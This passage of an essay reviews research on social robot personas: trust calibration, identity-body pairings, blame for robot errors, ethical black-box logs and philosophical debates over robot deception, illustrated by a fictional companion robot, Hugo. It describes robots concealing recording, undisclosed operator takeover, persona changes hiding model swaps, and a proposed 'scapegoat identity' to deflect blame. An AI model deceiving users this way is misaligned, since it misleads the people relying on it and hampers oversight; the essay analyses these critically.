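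How much someone should rely on a robot depends on how much harm an error does as well as how often errors happen. These people's robot fed the cat on 25 of the 28 days (89%), and on average they left it unchecked on only about 62% of days, so by the subtraction above they trusted it too little. But the cat could survive only two and a half days without food, so they needed to check every second day, more often than they did even in the first week. Similarly, Walter should probably ask a pharmacist about a dangerous drug combination even if his robot is right 95% of the time.

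### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when an engaging robot starts to fail. The details here come from Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, and said the same things to the rest without moving.

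The men chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds. It behaved sensibly in the first two of three rounds. In the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices. The men reported much less trust in both versions, and Pepper's influence on their decisions fell by more than half.

Errors by the expressive Pepper also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. The men's levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, rose, but those with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a sign of suspicion.

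Accounts of the study differ on how much expressiveness mattered. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Ayaz and colleagues, who ran the study, report more cautiously that errors reduced trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains responded. Only the expressive robot showed a pattern linking brain activity to oxytocin, then to distrust, and then to ignored advice, but this finding comes from exploratory analyses. The faulty round also came last in the main experiment, although a check that varied the order gave limited support for the same pattern.

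The researchers conclude that reliability has to come before charm, and de Visser adds that designers should calibrate trust rather than maximise it. That seems right, and the men's loss of trust was fairly well calibrated, since they followed Pepper's advice less once it had become worse. But Pepper's failures were obvious. Walter's robot could give him a wrong answer about his tablets as courteously as a right one, so its manner would give him no reason for suspicion. Pepper's manners and reasoning also deteriorated together, so the experiment can't show which the men reacted to. A better test for a stable persona would keep the robot polite while its advice got worse.

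### Whether robots should adapt to each user

Some researchers think a robot should suit its user rather than treat everyone alike. In *User—robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy*, Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić (2008) built a robot that coached people through exercises without touching them. Its style ranged from challenging, for extroverts, to nurturing, for introverts. In further experiments it adjusted its distance, speed and speech to the user's personality and performance. People preferred a robot whose personality matched theirs. *User personality matching with a hands-off robot for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy*, another 2008 paper on this kind of robot, reports the same preference.

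*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 studies of personality matching, with 980 participants in total. The average correlation between matching and acceptance of the robot was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.43), which accounts for about 6% of the variation in acceptance. The results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain.

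"Acceptance" here mostly means liking, enjoyment or preference. The researchers classified 24 outcomes, only three of them as trust. One of those three was the total time people spent on a puzzle task with a robot. It came from *Look Like Me*, a 2015 study in which Andrist, Mutlu and Tapus used a robot's gaze to match its personality to the user's, with the aim of motivating people. Someone can spend a long time on puzzles with a robot without believing what it tells them. None of the 24 outcomes measured actual use of a robot outside the experiment.

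Esterwood and colleagues also recommend matching for older users, because the effect was significant at ages 45 to 64 but not among younger adults. However, the result for the older group comes from two studies, and its average of 0.24 falls well within the younger group's interval of −0.22 to 0.52. The evidence therefore doesn't show that age makes a difference, and we can conclude little from it about someone of Walter's age.

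Matching therefore seems to make robots slightly more likeable, at least when people can perceive the robot's personality. The specialists consulted by Ashok and colleagues doubted that people can. Matching also has the same drawback as constancy. If Walter likes his robot more because it resembles him, he may rely on it more for every subject, including the one where it is wrong 40% of the time.

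Oechsner and Ullrich instead propose a robot whose personality adapts over time. It would be outgoing and explain itself often at first, then become quieter and explain less as the user gets to know it. They expect an always extroverted companion to become draining, which is plausible, but they report no experiment to test it. They recognise that people dislike fluctuating personalities, so they conclude that the changes must "fly under the radar".

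This last suggestion conflicts with their argument for predictability. If users can't notice a change, they can't allow for it when they predict what the robot will do. The timing is also bad, because the robot would explain itself least once people were used to it, which is when participants in the cat experiment checked least.

The experiments above can't settle this question because none of them followed people for months. The geography game lasted a few weeks at most, the four weeks of cat feeding were imaginary, and the men met Pepper for one session. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), most measures of people's relationship with a robot did not change between two sessions, but two sessions can't show what would happen over a year. Oechsner and Ullrich attribute the shortage of long studies partly to the use of hidden operators, who are hard to keep at their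 posts for months. Longer trials should become easier as robots come to work without operators, as one did in a 2026 pilot by Heron and Lau, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*.

In the meantime, designers can distinguish changes in tone from changes in substance. Walter's robot could speak more slowly, joke less or use shorter sentences if he prefers, and this need not affect what he does about his medicines. Its role, limits and advice should not vary with his personality. A company could check this by asking the robot the same question in each of its styles and comparing what a user would do after each answer.

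Some adaptations that seem to change only the robot's tone would fail that check. If a nurturing coach lets a patient stop after eight arm lifts and a challenging one insists on twelve, the choice of personality has changed the treatment. Similarly, if Walter gets irritated whenever his robot tells him to ask the pharmacist, and the robot learns to stop saying it, he would find the robot more agreeable but lose the one piece of advice that protected him from its mistakes.

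A robot can also vary its tone in a way that improves calibration. It could keep the same name, voice and patience, but vary how confident it sounds. It could tell Walter plainly when to take his tablets but, whenever he asks about drug interactions, say that it often gets these wrong and he should call the pharmacist. Its confidence would then match its reliability rather than Walter's taste, and he could learn to predict where it is likely to fail.

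## Who is answerable when identity and machine come apart

If Walter takes a dangerous combination of tablets on his robot's advice, he will probably say that the robot told him to. "The robot" could mean the machine in his kitchen, the character that speaks through it, or the software, which may be advising thousands of other people. Only the company behind all three can correct the fault or compensate him. This confusion seldom arises with human advisers, because a person has one body and one identity for life, whereas designers can pair a robot's identities and bodies in almost any way.

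### Four ways to pair identities with bodies

In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019) compared four arrangements of identity and body. In the most familiar, one-for-one, each body has its own identity, as Beth's and Walter's robots do. In one-for-all, a single identity occupies many bodies at once, as if every robot in Walter's clinic were the same nurse. In re-embodiment, one identity moves between bodies, so Walter's companion might move from the robot in his kitchen to one at the clinic and greet him there. In co-embodiment, two or more identities share a body, so Walter's companion and the clinic's receptionist might take turns speaking through the same robot.

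Eighteen people acted out scenes with such robots. *Robot Embodiment & Re-Embodiment*, a poster by the same team (Zimmerman, Steinfeld and colleagues), describes them having a photo taken for a driving licence, checking on a problem at work from home, waiting in a coffee shop for hospital X-rays, and discussing chores with a home agent while riding in a self-driving car. The method, called user enactment, uses mock-ups and hidden operators. People were comfortable with an identity that moved between machines, and within one service they found it more efficient. They had doubts when a task needed expertise or concentration, and they struggled to make sense of two identities in one body.

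Reig, Luria and colleagues (2020), in *Not Some Random Agent*, followed this up with 48 people aged 20 to 76, in pairs who knew each other. Each pair visited a mock clinic for a flu shot, a department store and a hotel, where they met a cardboard robot with a tablet for a head. In one version, the robot had a single agent that belonged to the business. In the second, the business gave each customer a separate agent, and both agents used the same robot. In the third, each person had a "life agent" that followed them everywhere and took over whatever robot was there.

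The life agent was the most comfortable choice for 22 people, the single business agent for 13 and the separate business agents for 5. One person compared the business's agent to "just some random person". Yet people reported less trust in the life agent than in the business's agent. The difference was probably small, since Reig and colleagues describe the questionnaire results as fairly uniform. Judging by the interviews, it may have been because people doubted that one agent could be good at everything. Nine raised expertise in the clinic, six in the store and two in the hotel. One participant pointed out that a customer who gets wrong information in a shop can find the item himself, but he can't correct the wrong medicine.

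This objection partly assumes that an agent, like a person, can't become a nurse just by walking into a clinic. A life agent could in principle gain access to the clinic's data and equipment when it arrived. But Walter couldn't tell whether it had, because his companion would sound just as it did at home. *Human-Robot Collaboration with Distributed and Embodied Intelligence*, Zimmerman and Steinfeld's 2021 summary of eight studies, reports a similar objection to an agent that moves from airline check-in to co-pilot. It concludes that roles that involve great expertise and high status should always have a dedicated robot.

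People disagreed more about privacy. In the clinic, one participant's life agent announced that a parcel had arrived at home, and the other's announced that a flight was late. Some found this useful, and others found it awkward in front of other people. People didn't expect two agents in one robot to exchange private information deliberately, but they worried that a malfunction might mix up their data. Others felt safer with a life agent because they would no longer have to give their details to every new business.

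The 2019 team's poster gives the example of someone who tells the Alexa device at home about their medical history and later talks to an Alexa device in a hotel room. Whether the hotel now has that history depends on where the companies store the data and what they have agreed to share, though the shared name suggests that the person is talking to the same listener. Zimmerman and Steinfeld found that ownership had a large effect on trust in robots that need personal information, and that people wanted to know whom an agent worked for.

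Reig and colleagues' participants also asked for a clear sign whenever control passed from one agent to another. Many did not notice that the agents had different voices, although they did notice the names and pictures on the screen. One hidden researcher had operated all five agents, and a company could presumably do the reverse and have several people operate a single character.

### How people divide trust and blame

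Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Identity Performance in Multi-Robot Distributed Systems*, give an example from a space station where one system controls several flying robots called Astrobees. Astrobee 2 finds an air leak while an astronaut is beside another robot. That robot could report the leak as its own finding, say that Astrobee 2 found it, or speak as Astrobee 2. The information would be the same, but depending on how the robot reports it, she might come to trust the whole system, a particular robot, or an identity that can speak from any body.

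Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) tested whether people trust a robot's body and its identity separately. *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory* (Bejarano and Williams, 2024) describes the original study, in which 210 people watched online videos of a purple Astrobee called Bumble and a yellow one called Honey. Bumble flew away and either discovered an air leak or caused one. The yellow robot then reported what had happened, either in Honey's voice or in Bumble's, as if Bumble had taken over its body. Participants rated each body and each identity. When Bumble had caused the leak, the identity "Bumble" lost more trust than the purple body did.

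The names were a possible flaw in the original study, since "Bumble" sounds clumsy and "Honey" sounds sweet. Bejarano and Williams repeated it with 189 people and called the robots Andrew and Tyler, or Sarah and Lauren. The identity that had caused the leak again lost more trust than its body. People also lost trust in the yellow body, which had only reported the leak, and the researchers compare this to shooting the messenger. The replication did not reproduce the original finding that people were less inclined to see the yellow body as something one could sensibly trust if Bumble had spoken through it.

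People can reasonably trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees. Walter might trust his robot's arm not to spill his tea while doubting what the character says about drugs. But both studies asked about body and identity in separate questions, which may have prompted people to separate them. Participants also only watched videos, so neither study shows how people would treat a robot they lived with.

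Whether people see robots as separate individuals depends a good deal on how the robots introduce themselves. In *You Had Me at Hello* (2022), Bejarano, Reig and colleagues showed 166 people animated drawings of three robots behind a help desk, with each person seeing seven of 42 versions of the introduction. The versions differed in whether the robots had separate names and voices or shared one name and one voice, whether they said "I am" or "We are", and whether they spoke in turn or together. Participants then described whom they thought they were dealing with. One wrote, "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units."

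People rated how unified each group of robots seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Groups whose robots had separate names and voices averaged 54, and groups whose robots shared both averaged 80. Groups averaged 66 when the robots introduced themselves using only "I am" and 87 when they used "We are". A few people even thought that one robot owned the others, though almost never when each had its own name and voice. These were first impressions of drawings, and the researchers did not test every combination of cues, so it is unclear exactly how much each cue contributes. But the drawings gave no information about the software, so a company could run three robots on one program and lead customers to see either one culprit or three just by changing the script.

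Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*, divided a single robot in this way and asked people whom they blamed for its mistakes. They used Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with a camera for a head and a long arm with a gripper. Its speech was scripted, and a hidden experimenter triggered some of its actions, but it handled the blocks by itself. The analysis covered 36 people, mostly students, in three groups of 12. One group met a single character called Ping. Another met Ping and Pong, who shared the whole robot. For the third group, Ping controlled the head and wheels, while Pong controlled the arm and gripper and spoke through a speaker on the wrist.

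The researchers planned for the robot to fail in two tasks. While sorting blocks, it twice failed to grasp one and later dropped another off the table. In a joint task, it swept everyone's blocks onto the floor. All 12 people who met only Ping blamed Ping after both tasks. After the sorting task, 8 of the 12 who met a divided robot blamed Pong, while 8 of the 12 who met two characters sharing the robot blamed both. The pattern was similar in the joint task but not statistically significant, perhaps because the sweep used the wheels as well as the arm.

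Moore and colleagues also predicted that people would keep trusting Ping but lose trust in Pong. Their main analysis did not support this. The effect appeared only in an exploratory analysis, after they swapped the answers of four people who seemed to have confused the two names. In that analysis, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.5 to 3.1 out of 7, while Ping's hardly changed. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people can blame one part of a robot, but only weak evidence that they keep trusting the other part.

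### Type and token

Even a robot with one body and one name has a kind of double identity. Philosophers call the word "the" a type and each printed occurrence of it on this page a token. Walter's robot is likewise a token of a model that the company sells to many people, but it has its own scratches and its own history with him. Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, argue that people can be misled or hurt when they don't know whether they are dealing with the type or the token. They want designers to anticipate this confusion in three areas: memory, moral appeals and replacement. They don't try to settle what a robot really is.

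A person who confides in a robot may assume that the secret stays in that machine. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a care-home resident who relies on one robot to remind them of fading private memories and tell no one else, and a therapy robot that knows where a patient's injuries are and can pass this on to every other robot in the building. The patient may well benefit if the next robot knows which shoulder to avoid. But patients can't decide what to tell a robot unless they know who else will receive it. Arnold and Scheutz therefore suggest that robots should present themselves as channels as well as individuals.

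The confusion also affects the reasons a robot gives. Suppose Walter asks why he should go for a walk. His robot could answer that walking is good for circulation, which every robot of its type would say, or that he didn't exercise yesterday, which depends on its history with him. Walter might also ask why *this* robot thinks he should go. A doctor can answer that kind of question personally, by saying which specialist she would choose for her own child. A robot has no child and no health of its own, so it can only explain what its designers built it to promote, what information it used and how it reached its conclusion.

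That explanation would also help Walter's family know what to complain about. If a general rule caused the bad advice, everyone with that model is getting it and the company should change the rule. If the cause was that the robot had recorded Walter's knee operation as a hip operation, the company needs to correct one record.

How much a particular machine matters depends partly on whether it can be replaced. Arnold and Scheutz describe a road repair robot that could save a child from traffic at the cost of its own destruction. If another robot can easily take its place, it should presumably save the child. The choice is harder for a rescue robot in a collapsing building if it is the only one available and many people still need it. At home, the user may care about the particular machine even when the company does not. Some Roomba owners, and soldiers who used bomb-disposal robots, wanted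 their own damaged machine back instead of a working copy.

Arnold and Scheutz recommend that designers prepare people for a robot's replacement and pass important information to its successor. This is sensible, because Walter shouldn't have to explain his medical history again whenever a motor fails. But the more completely a company transfers the robot's name, voice and memories, the easier it is to replace the machine without telling him. It is also easier to leave him uninformed about changes that affect him more than a new motor would.

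### What one name can cover

Suppose Walter calls his robot Hugo. In March, the manufacturer replaces the language model that writes Hugo's replies. In April, a larger company buys the manufacturer, along with its records of customers' conversations. In May, the new owner opens a call centre, where staff take over whenever the software can't work out what a customer wants. They type an answer, and the robot reads it aloud in Hugo's voice. Nobody tells Walter any of this. Hugo still greets him by name, asks about his tomatoes and remembers his late wife's birthday.

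In June, Walter asks Hugo whether he can take ibuprofen for his knee. Walter already takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the two together increase the risk of serious bleeding. Hugo tells him it will be fine. A week later, Walter's daughter Ruth notices large bruises on his arms and asks what he has been taking. The answer surprises her, because Hugo always used to tell him to ring the pharmacist about combining drugs.

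Ruth noticed the change because Hugo had been consistent and she knew what it normally said. She also has a name to put in her complaint. A carer who visits twice a week could have noticed the change too.

But nobody can tell from "Hugo gave my father dangerous advice" what went wrong. The new model may have followed the old instructions less carefully. The new owner may have removed the advice to ring the pharmacist because customers found it annoying. Or someone in the call centre may have typed the answer without seeing that Walter takes warfarin. Depending on the cause, the company would have to fix the model, reverse its policy or stop call-centre staff from answering medical questions. A fault in the model could endanger every customer, while one employee's mistake might endanger only Walter.

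The name also makes Hugo's record look longer than it is. Walter may think that Hugo has given him good advice for a year, when the current model has been answering for three months and the employee may have started on Monday. Past accuracy is good evidence about future accuracy only if the same thing is producing the answers. A constant persona encourages Walter to transfer the trust he built on earlier answers to a model and people who didn't give them.

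He also doesn't know who is listening. He may have told Hugo about his debts when a small local firm ran the service, and a company he has never heard of now holds the record of that conversation. He may also speak more freely than he would if he knew that an employee could hear him. Whether or not Hugo's silence about all this counts as deception, it clearly makes Hugo harder to supervise.

### What oversight needs besides a persona

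Ruth needs a record of events to find out what happened. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar fictional case, in which a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot failed, and the manufacturer might lack the tools to investigate. The paper includes psychological harms, such as relying on a robot too much, among the accidents that need investigating.

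Aircraft carry flight data recorders for this purpose. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, called an ethical black box. It would record what a robot sensed, what it did and, as *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) emphasises, the internal states that led to a decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. The table lists some of the draft's fields and what Ruth could learn from each.

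| Field | Status in the draft | What Ruth could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Robot name | Required | That the robot was Hugo |
| Manufacturer | Required | Who made it |
| Responsible person and contact details | Required | Whom to ring |
| Operator | Optional | Which organisation was running it |
| Robot version number | Optional | Whether it was a newer version |
| Serial number | Optional | Which machine it was |
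| Text of replies | Optional | What it told her father |
| Decision and reason | Optional | Why it gave that answer |

The required fields would give Ruth someone to contact, which many families don't have now, but most of what she needs to know is in optional fields. The draft's example gives the robot's name as "NAO", a model name, and leaves out the serial number, so it identifies the model but not the individual robot. "Operator" means an organisation (in the example, a laboratory), and the draft has no separate field to show that a person has taken control.

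The box also keeps limited history. It holds only one record of the robot's name, version and operator, with no room in that record for last month's version or the previous owner. When the event log is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. If Hugo wrote one entry a second and had room for a million, the log would cover about eleven and a half days. Ruth noticed the bruises after a week, so she would have about four and a half days to get someone to save it.

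Manufacturers can add fields to the draft. For a robot like Hugo, these should include the language model, the version of the standing prompt and the memories that the software retrieved for each answer. The company should also keep, outside the robot, a dated history of changes like the one in Fu and colleagues' system for tracking changes to a character. An investigator could then ask the March model and its predecessor the same question about ibuprofen and compare the answers.

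Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use its log to answer when someone asks, "Why did you just do that?", but point out that this would break the rule that data flows only one way. If the robot uses a language model, its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the original answer. Ruth would do better to consult the log itself, or an investigator who can read it.

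Logs can also intrude on privacy. The draft allows for sound clips and camera images, and few people would want a permanent recording of their kitchen. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* does not settle what the box should record, how often, or how to keep it private. For a question about medicines, the text of the conversation and the version records would probably be enough, and a company could store those without video.

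Using the evidence to prevent accidents also conflicts with using it to assign blame. The 2020 paper on accident investigation explains that air accident investigators keep their work separate from the assignment of blame so that staff will speak openly and everyone can learn from mistakes. Ruth wants the company to prevent another accident, but she may also want compensation. She needs an investigation in which staff can be honest and a separate way to hold the company liable.

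The robot has to disclose a human operator during the conversation, because a log entry can't help Walter decide what to say to a stranger. When an employee takes over, the robot could tell him so and show the employee's name until the software resumes. A change of voice alone would be too easy to miss, judging by Reig and colleagues' participants, one of whom complained that the robot never announced that one agent was logging off and another was logging on. Hugo's call centre would need a similar announcement each time a person took over.

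Disclosure could also lead people to blame the wrong person. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", where a human operator takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control. If the new owner gives an employee twenty seconds to answer and no access to Walter's list of medicines, the company bears most of the responsibility. Ruth should therefore find the company's name first, and the listed details should change on the day of the sale.

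### Whether a vivid persona shields its maker

Some people worry that a lively character like Hugo will draw blame away from the company. Jackson and colleagues raise this possibility almost as a design option. In their example, a central system that controls many robots and has to do something unpopular could attribute the act to a minor "scapegoat identity" to protect people's regard for the system as a whole. They add that someone would need to test whether this works.

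Moore and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a test. Based on its result, they suggest that designers give the tasks a robot often fails at to a smaller, specialised persona, so that users keep trusting the robot as a whole. This could help users calibrate their trust if the gripper is clumsy and the rest of the robot is reliable. It would mislead them if the same language model generated both personas' words. Suppose that "Hugo" chats and "Nurse Hugo" answers medical questions. Walter might stop trusting Nurse Hugo after the ibuprofen and then ask Hugo, which would use the same model.

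However, the experiment can't show that a persona protects its maker. Participants could blame Ping, Pong, both or neither, but the form didn't list the researchers, who were responsible because they had planned every failure. The Astrobee studies also measured trust in bodies and identities, not in the organisation behind them.

People can blame a robot's character without blaming the company any less. Ruth can be angry with Hugo and still sue the company. Some evidence suggests that dividing a system into characters could backfire, since people in the replication lost trust in a robot body that had only delivered bad news. People in Zimmerman and Steinfeld's studies also thought about the organisation behind an agent, at least when it needed their personal information. But in both Astrobee studies, the identity that caused the air leak lost more trust than its body, so people seem ready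 to hold a character responsible. The worry that characters draw blame away from companies is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

A fairly simple experiment could test this worry directly. The same robot would give two groups the same wrong advice, but the first group would know it as a character with a name, a personality and a history with them, and the second as a plain device. Participants would rate separately how responsible the robot, its manufacturer and its operator were, and researchers would record whether participants complained and to whom. The worry would be justified if the first group blamed the manufacturer less or complained to it less often.

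The complaints might matter more than the ratings. If Ruth tells Hugo that its advice was dangerous, Hugo will probably apologise, and sound sincere enough that she may feel she has dealt with the problem. But the apology changes nothing in the model, the policy or the call centre, and the company may never hear about the complaint. Hugo should instead forward the complaint to the company and give Ruth the company's name, a number to ring and a reference for the log entry.

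## When a persona deceives

Hugo kept the same voice after the call centre opened, and Walter kept believing what he had before, though Hugo had never claimed that software wrote all its answers. Most people would probably call that deception. They would disagree more about a robot that tells a lonely man it is happy to see him. Philosophers disagree about this too, partly over what counts as deception and partly over what makes it wrong.

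### Comfort, harm and betrayal

Suppose Walter comes home after a week in hospital, Hugo says "I'm so glad you're back", and Walter feels less alone. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that this kind of comfort does not serve him. If he feels cared for, he must believe, perhaps without noticing, that Hugo cares about him, and Hugo does not. People want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. The Sparrows support this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick about a machine that gives people convincing experiences of a much better life. Most of us would refuse to move into it, because we might be happier inside but would not be better off.

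The Sparrows also think people have a duty to see the world as it is, though they consider failing to do so a minor fault. They are harsher on those who want to put robots in caring roles, because they think deceiving people on purpose, even for the sake of their happiness, treats them as objects to manipulate.

This argument works only if the comfort depends on the false belief. In a footnote, the Sparrows consider people who enjoy a robot without any delusion about it. They compare this pleasure to an interesting view from a window, which is nice to have but no substitute for human contact. They were guessing about robots that, in their opinion, could not interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. Robots with language models can keep a conversation going for much longer, so the guess needs testing. The argument also doesn't cover benefits outside the mind. If Hugo's enthusiasm gets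 Walter to do his knee exercises, Walter's knee gets stronger whatever he believes about Hugo.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception doesn't require an intention, so a manufacturer that never meant to deceive anyone could still be open to the Sparrows' objection. The viceroy butterfly fools birds without intending to, because it has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. Similarly, Hugo deceives Walter if its behaviour leads him to believe that it cares about him, even if everyone at the company only wanted to make a pleasant product.

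The Sharkeys treat whether a deception is wrong as a separate question, which depends on its likely effects on individuals and society. A robot that performs at a show may fool some of the audience harmlessly. But someone who believes that a robot cares about him may follow bad advice or neglect his friends, and his family may visit less because they think the robot keeps him company. People who overestimate what a robot understands may also trust it with decisions it can't make. The Sharkeys doubt, for example, that a robot minding a child could tell whether the child was using scissors for a craft project or about to put them in a toaster.

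Judging deception by its effects requires knowing what those effects are. The Sharkeys concede that there is little clear evidence of long-term harm to children, because no ethics committee would let researchers give children only robots for friends. A company could defend its robots by pointing out that nobody has proved any harm. The Sparrows would object to Walter's false belief even if it harmed no one, but the Sharkeys would not.

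Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that critics have conflated several kinds of deception, and distinguishes them by what the misleading signal is about. In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates someone's illness to sell a treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot appears to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability that it has, as when it turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

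Danaher would judge a robot's lies about the world by the same rules as human lies, but argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. Walter can't look into his daughter Ruth's mind, so he judges that she loves him from what she says and does. Danaher thinks the same kind of evidence should be enough for a robot. If its behaviour shows affection consistently and in enough different ways, people may treat the affection as genuine. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism, and presents it as a claim about evidence rather than about what minds are. Painted eyes are poor evidence that a robot can see, but it would be much better evidence if the robot's gaze followed Walter around the room and it could describe his jumper.

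On this view, consistency is what entitles people to treat a robot's affection as real, so a company that keeps Hugo's warmth perfectly steady makes it more genuine. The Sparrows would say the company has only prolonged the delusion.

We have good reason to doubt Danaher here, at least about robots that use language models. Ruth's affection best explains why she rings her father every evening, whereas Hugo acts warmly because a developer wrote "be warm" in the standing prompt and the model has learned from human writing what warm people say. Danaher argues that the lack of a brain or a living body shouldn't outweigh consistent behaviour. But the prompt is a different sort of evidence, because it explains why the behaviour occurs, and the company could make Hugo cold by changing one line.

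Danaher criticizes hidden state deception most strongly, since it can amount to betrayal. Danaher borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which involve a shared history and duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a companion invites people into a thick relation, so secret recording by the robot is worse than by a phone. Danaher admits the irony that this reasoning depends on the relationship being real, since there seems to be no friendship to betray if all the robot's affection is fake.

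But it seems possible to keep Danaher's conclusion without ethical behaviourism. A swindler who befriends a widower to get at his savings betrays him, although the friendship was false from the start. The widower's trust was real, and the swindler encouraged it and then used it against him. A company that records people through a friendly robot could wrong them in the same way.

### Whether users are taking part in a fiction

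All these accounts assume somebody might hold a false belief, but some researchers doubt that many people do. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic. The magician and the audience produce the illusion together, and the audience may know it is watching a trick.

Clark and Fischer (2023) develop a similar idea in more detail in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They argue that people chat with a robot as if with a person, while knowing it is a machine, because they treat it as a depiction of a character, as they would a puppet or a statue. Someone who looks at Michelangelo's *David* can think about a block of marble, a figure of a man, or the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. Likewise, Walter can think of Hugo as plastic and motors, as a figure with a face and a voice, or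 as a character who enjoys hearing about tomatoes, and he can switch easily between the three.

Clark and Fischer describe an exchange between a woman in Denmark and a serving robot called Smooth. The robot brought her a glass of water and said "Cheers!" in English. She lifted her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms to lift one. Then she leaned towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

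Clark and Fischer also cite a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, in which 90 children aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said Robovie had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in one question and the machine in the other. But the children may have meant the same thing both times. Most people think dogs have feelings, and people sell dogs. So the answers don't show that these children were pretending.

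In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer make two claims, one about what robots are and one about how people think of them. A waxwork policeman is still a depiction when a tourist mistakes it for a real one and asks it for directions. So Clark and Fischer could be right about what robots are but wrong about how Walter thinks of them, and only his beliefs determine whether Hugo deceives him.

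The fiction defence fails most obviously when the user can't tell that there is a fiction, as a very young child may not. But a competent adult can also be unable to tell which parts are fictional. Walter knows that "I love tomatoes" is pretence and that "take the white tablet at eight" is not. But he can't tell whether "I'm keeping an eye on your breathing" is friendly talk or a report from a working sensor, because Hugo says everything in the same voice. Carroll (2023) similarly observes in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy* that social robots conflate the character with the prop that depicts it.

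It also fails when the user can't leave. Someone who tires of a play can go home, and the woman in Denmark could turn to her friends. But Walter relies on Hugo to remind him about his tablets. If he wants to know whether the machine is recording him, he has to ask the character, and the character will answer. Because he can't step out of the fiction, he has no chance to check what is true.

Even a user who understands the fiction and could leave it may lose something by acting on it. As Clark and Fischer explain, people who watch a film imagine themselves in the characters' world, but people who talk to a puppet or a robot imagine the character in their own. Their actions towards the character therefore have real consequences. If Walter stays at home because the robot Hugo "gets lonely", he loses an afternoon with his friends. If Beth tells her robot a secret, the company may have a recording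 of it, which is not a risk with her teddy bear.

### What people say they will accept

Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, asked people about a deception they had just experienced. In a laboratory, 92 adults did a mock exercise session with the robot Pepper and could stop whenever they liked. The paper mentions no hidden operator controlling the robot. Pepper told some people it was pleased to meet them and responded sympathetically to how they felt about exercise. It claimed to share other people's preferences, such as whether it is better to work out alone. Both groups did significantly more repetitions than people to whom Pepper talked for just as long but in a socially neutral way.

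The researchers then explained why such behaviour might count as deceptive and asked participants what they thought. Only 3 of the 52 people who had met a humanlike version found its behaviour unacceptable. Most of the others said it was either not deceptive, often because Pepper was obviously a robot, or deceptive but acceptable. One participant "knew [Pepper] didn't really care", but said its interest still felt fairly genuine.

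This is evidence against the Sparrows' comparison with a view from a window. These people apparently had few illusions about Pepper, yet its friendliness made them exercise more. The Sparrows could reply that the friendliness worked unconsciously, since they count unconscious reactions as delusions too. But it is hard to see how someone who says plainly that a robot doesn't care has failed in a duty to see the world as it is.

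The researchers had not expected some participants to object that Pepper commented on their exercises without properly monitoring how they moved. One found it deceptive that the robot was so friendly but failed to point out mistakes. For Danaher, a pretended feeling and a pretended ability are both superficial states. But the difference matters in practice, because someone who wrongly believes that Pepper is checking his posture may injure himself.

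In a second study, 121 people watched videos of three versions of Pepper coaching an actor who played a patient with arthritis. The first version talked as if it had feelings, and said that it was pleased. The second was friendly but candid. It mentioned that people had built and programmed it, and said that the patient's therapist would be impressed. The third made no social conversation. On a five-point scale of likeability, the third version scored 3.31, the candid one 3.87 and the one that pretended to have feelings 4.02. The candid robot achieved about four-fifths of the gain in likeability without claiming to feel anything. The two friendly versions did not differ significantly in trustworthiness. Still, 60 of the 121 people would have preferred to work with the robot that pretended to have feelings.

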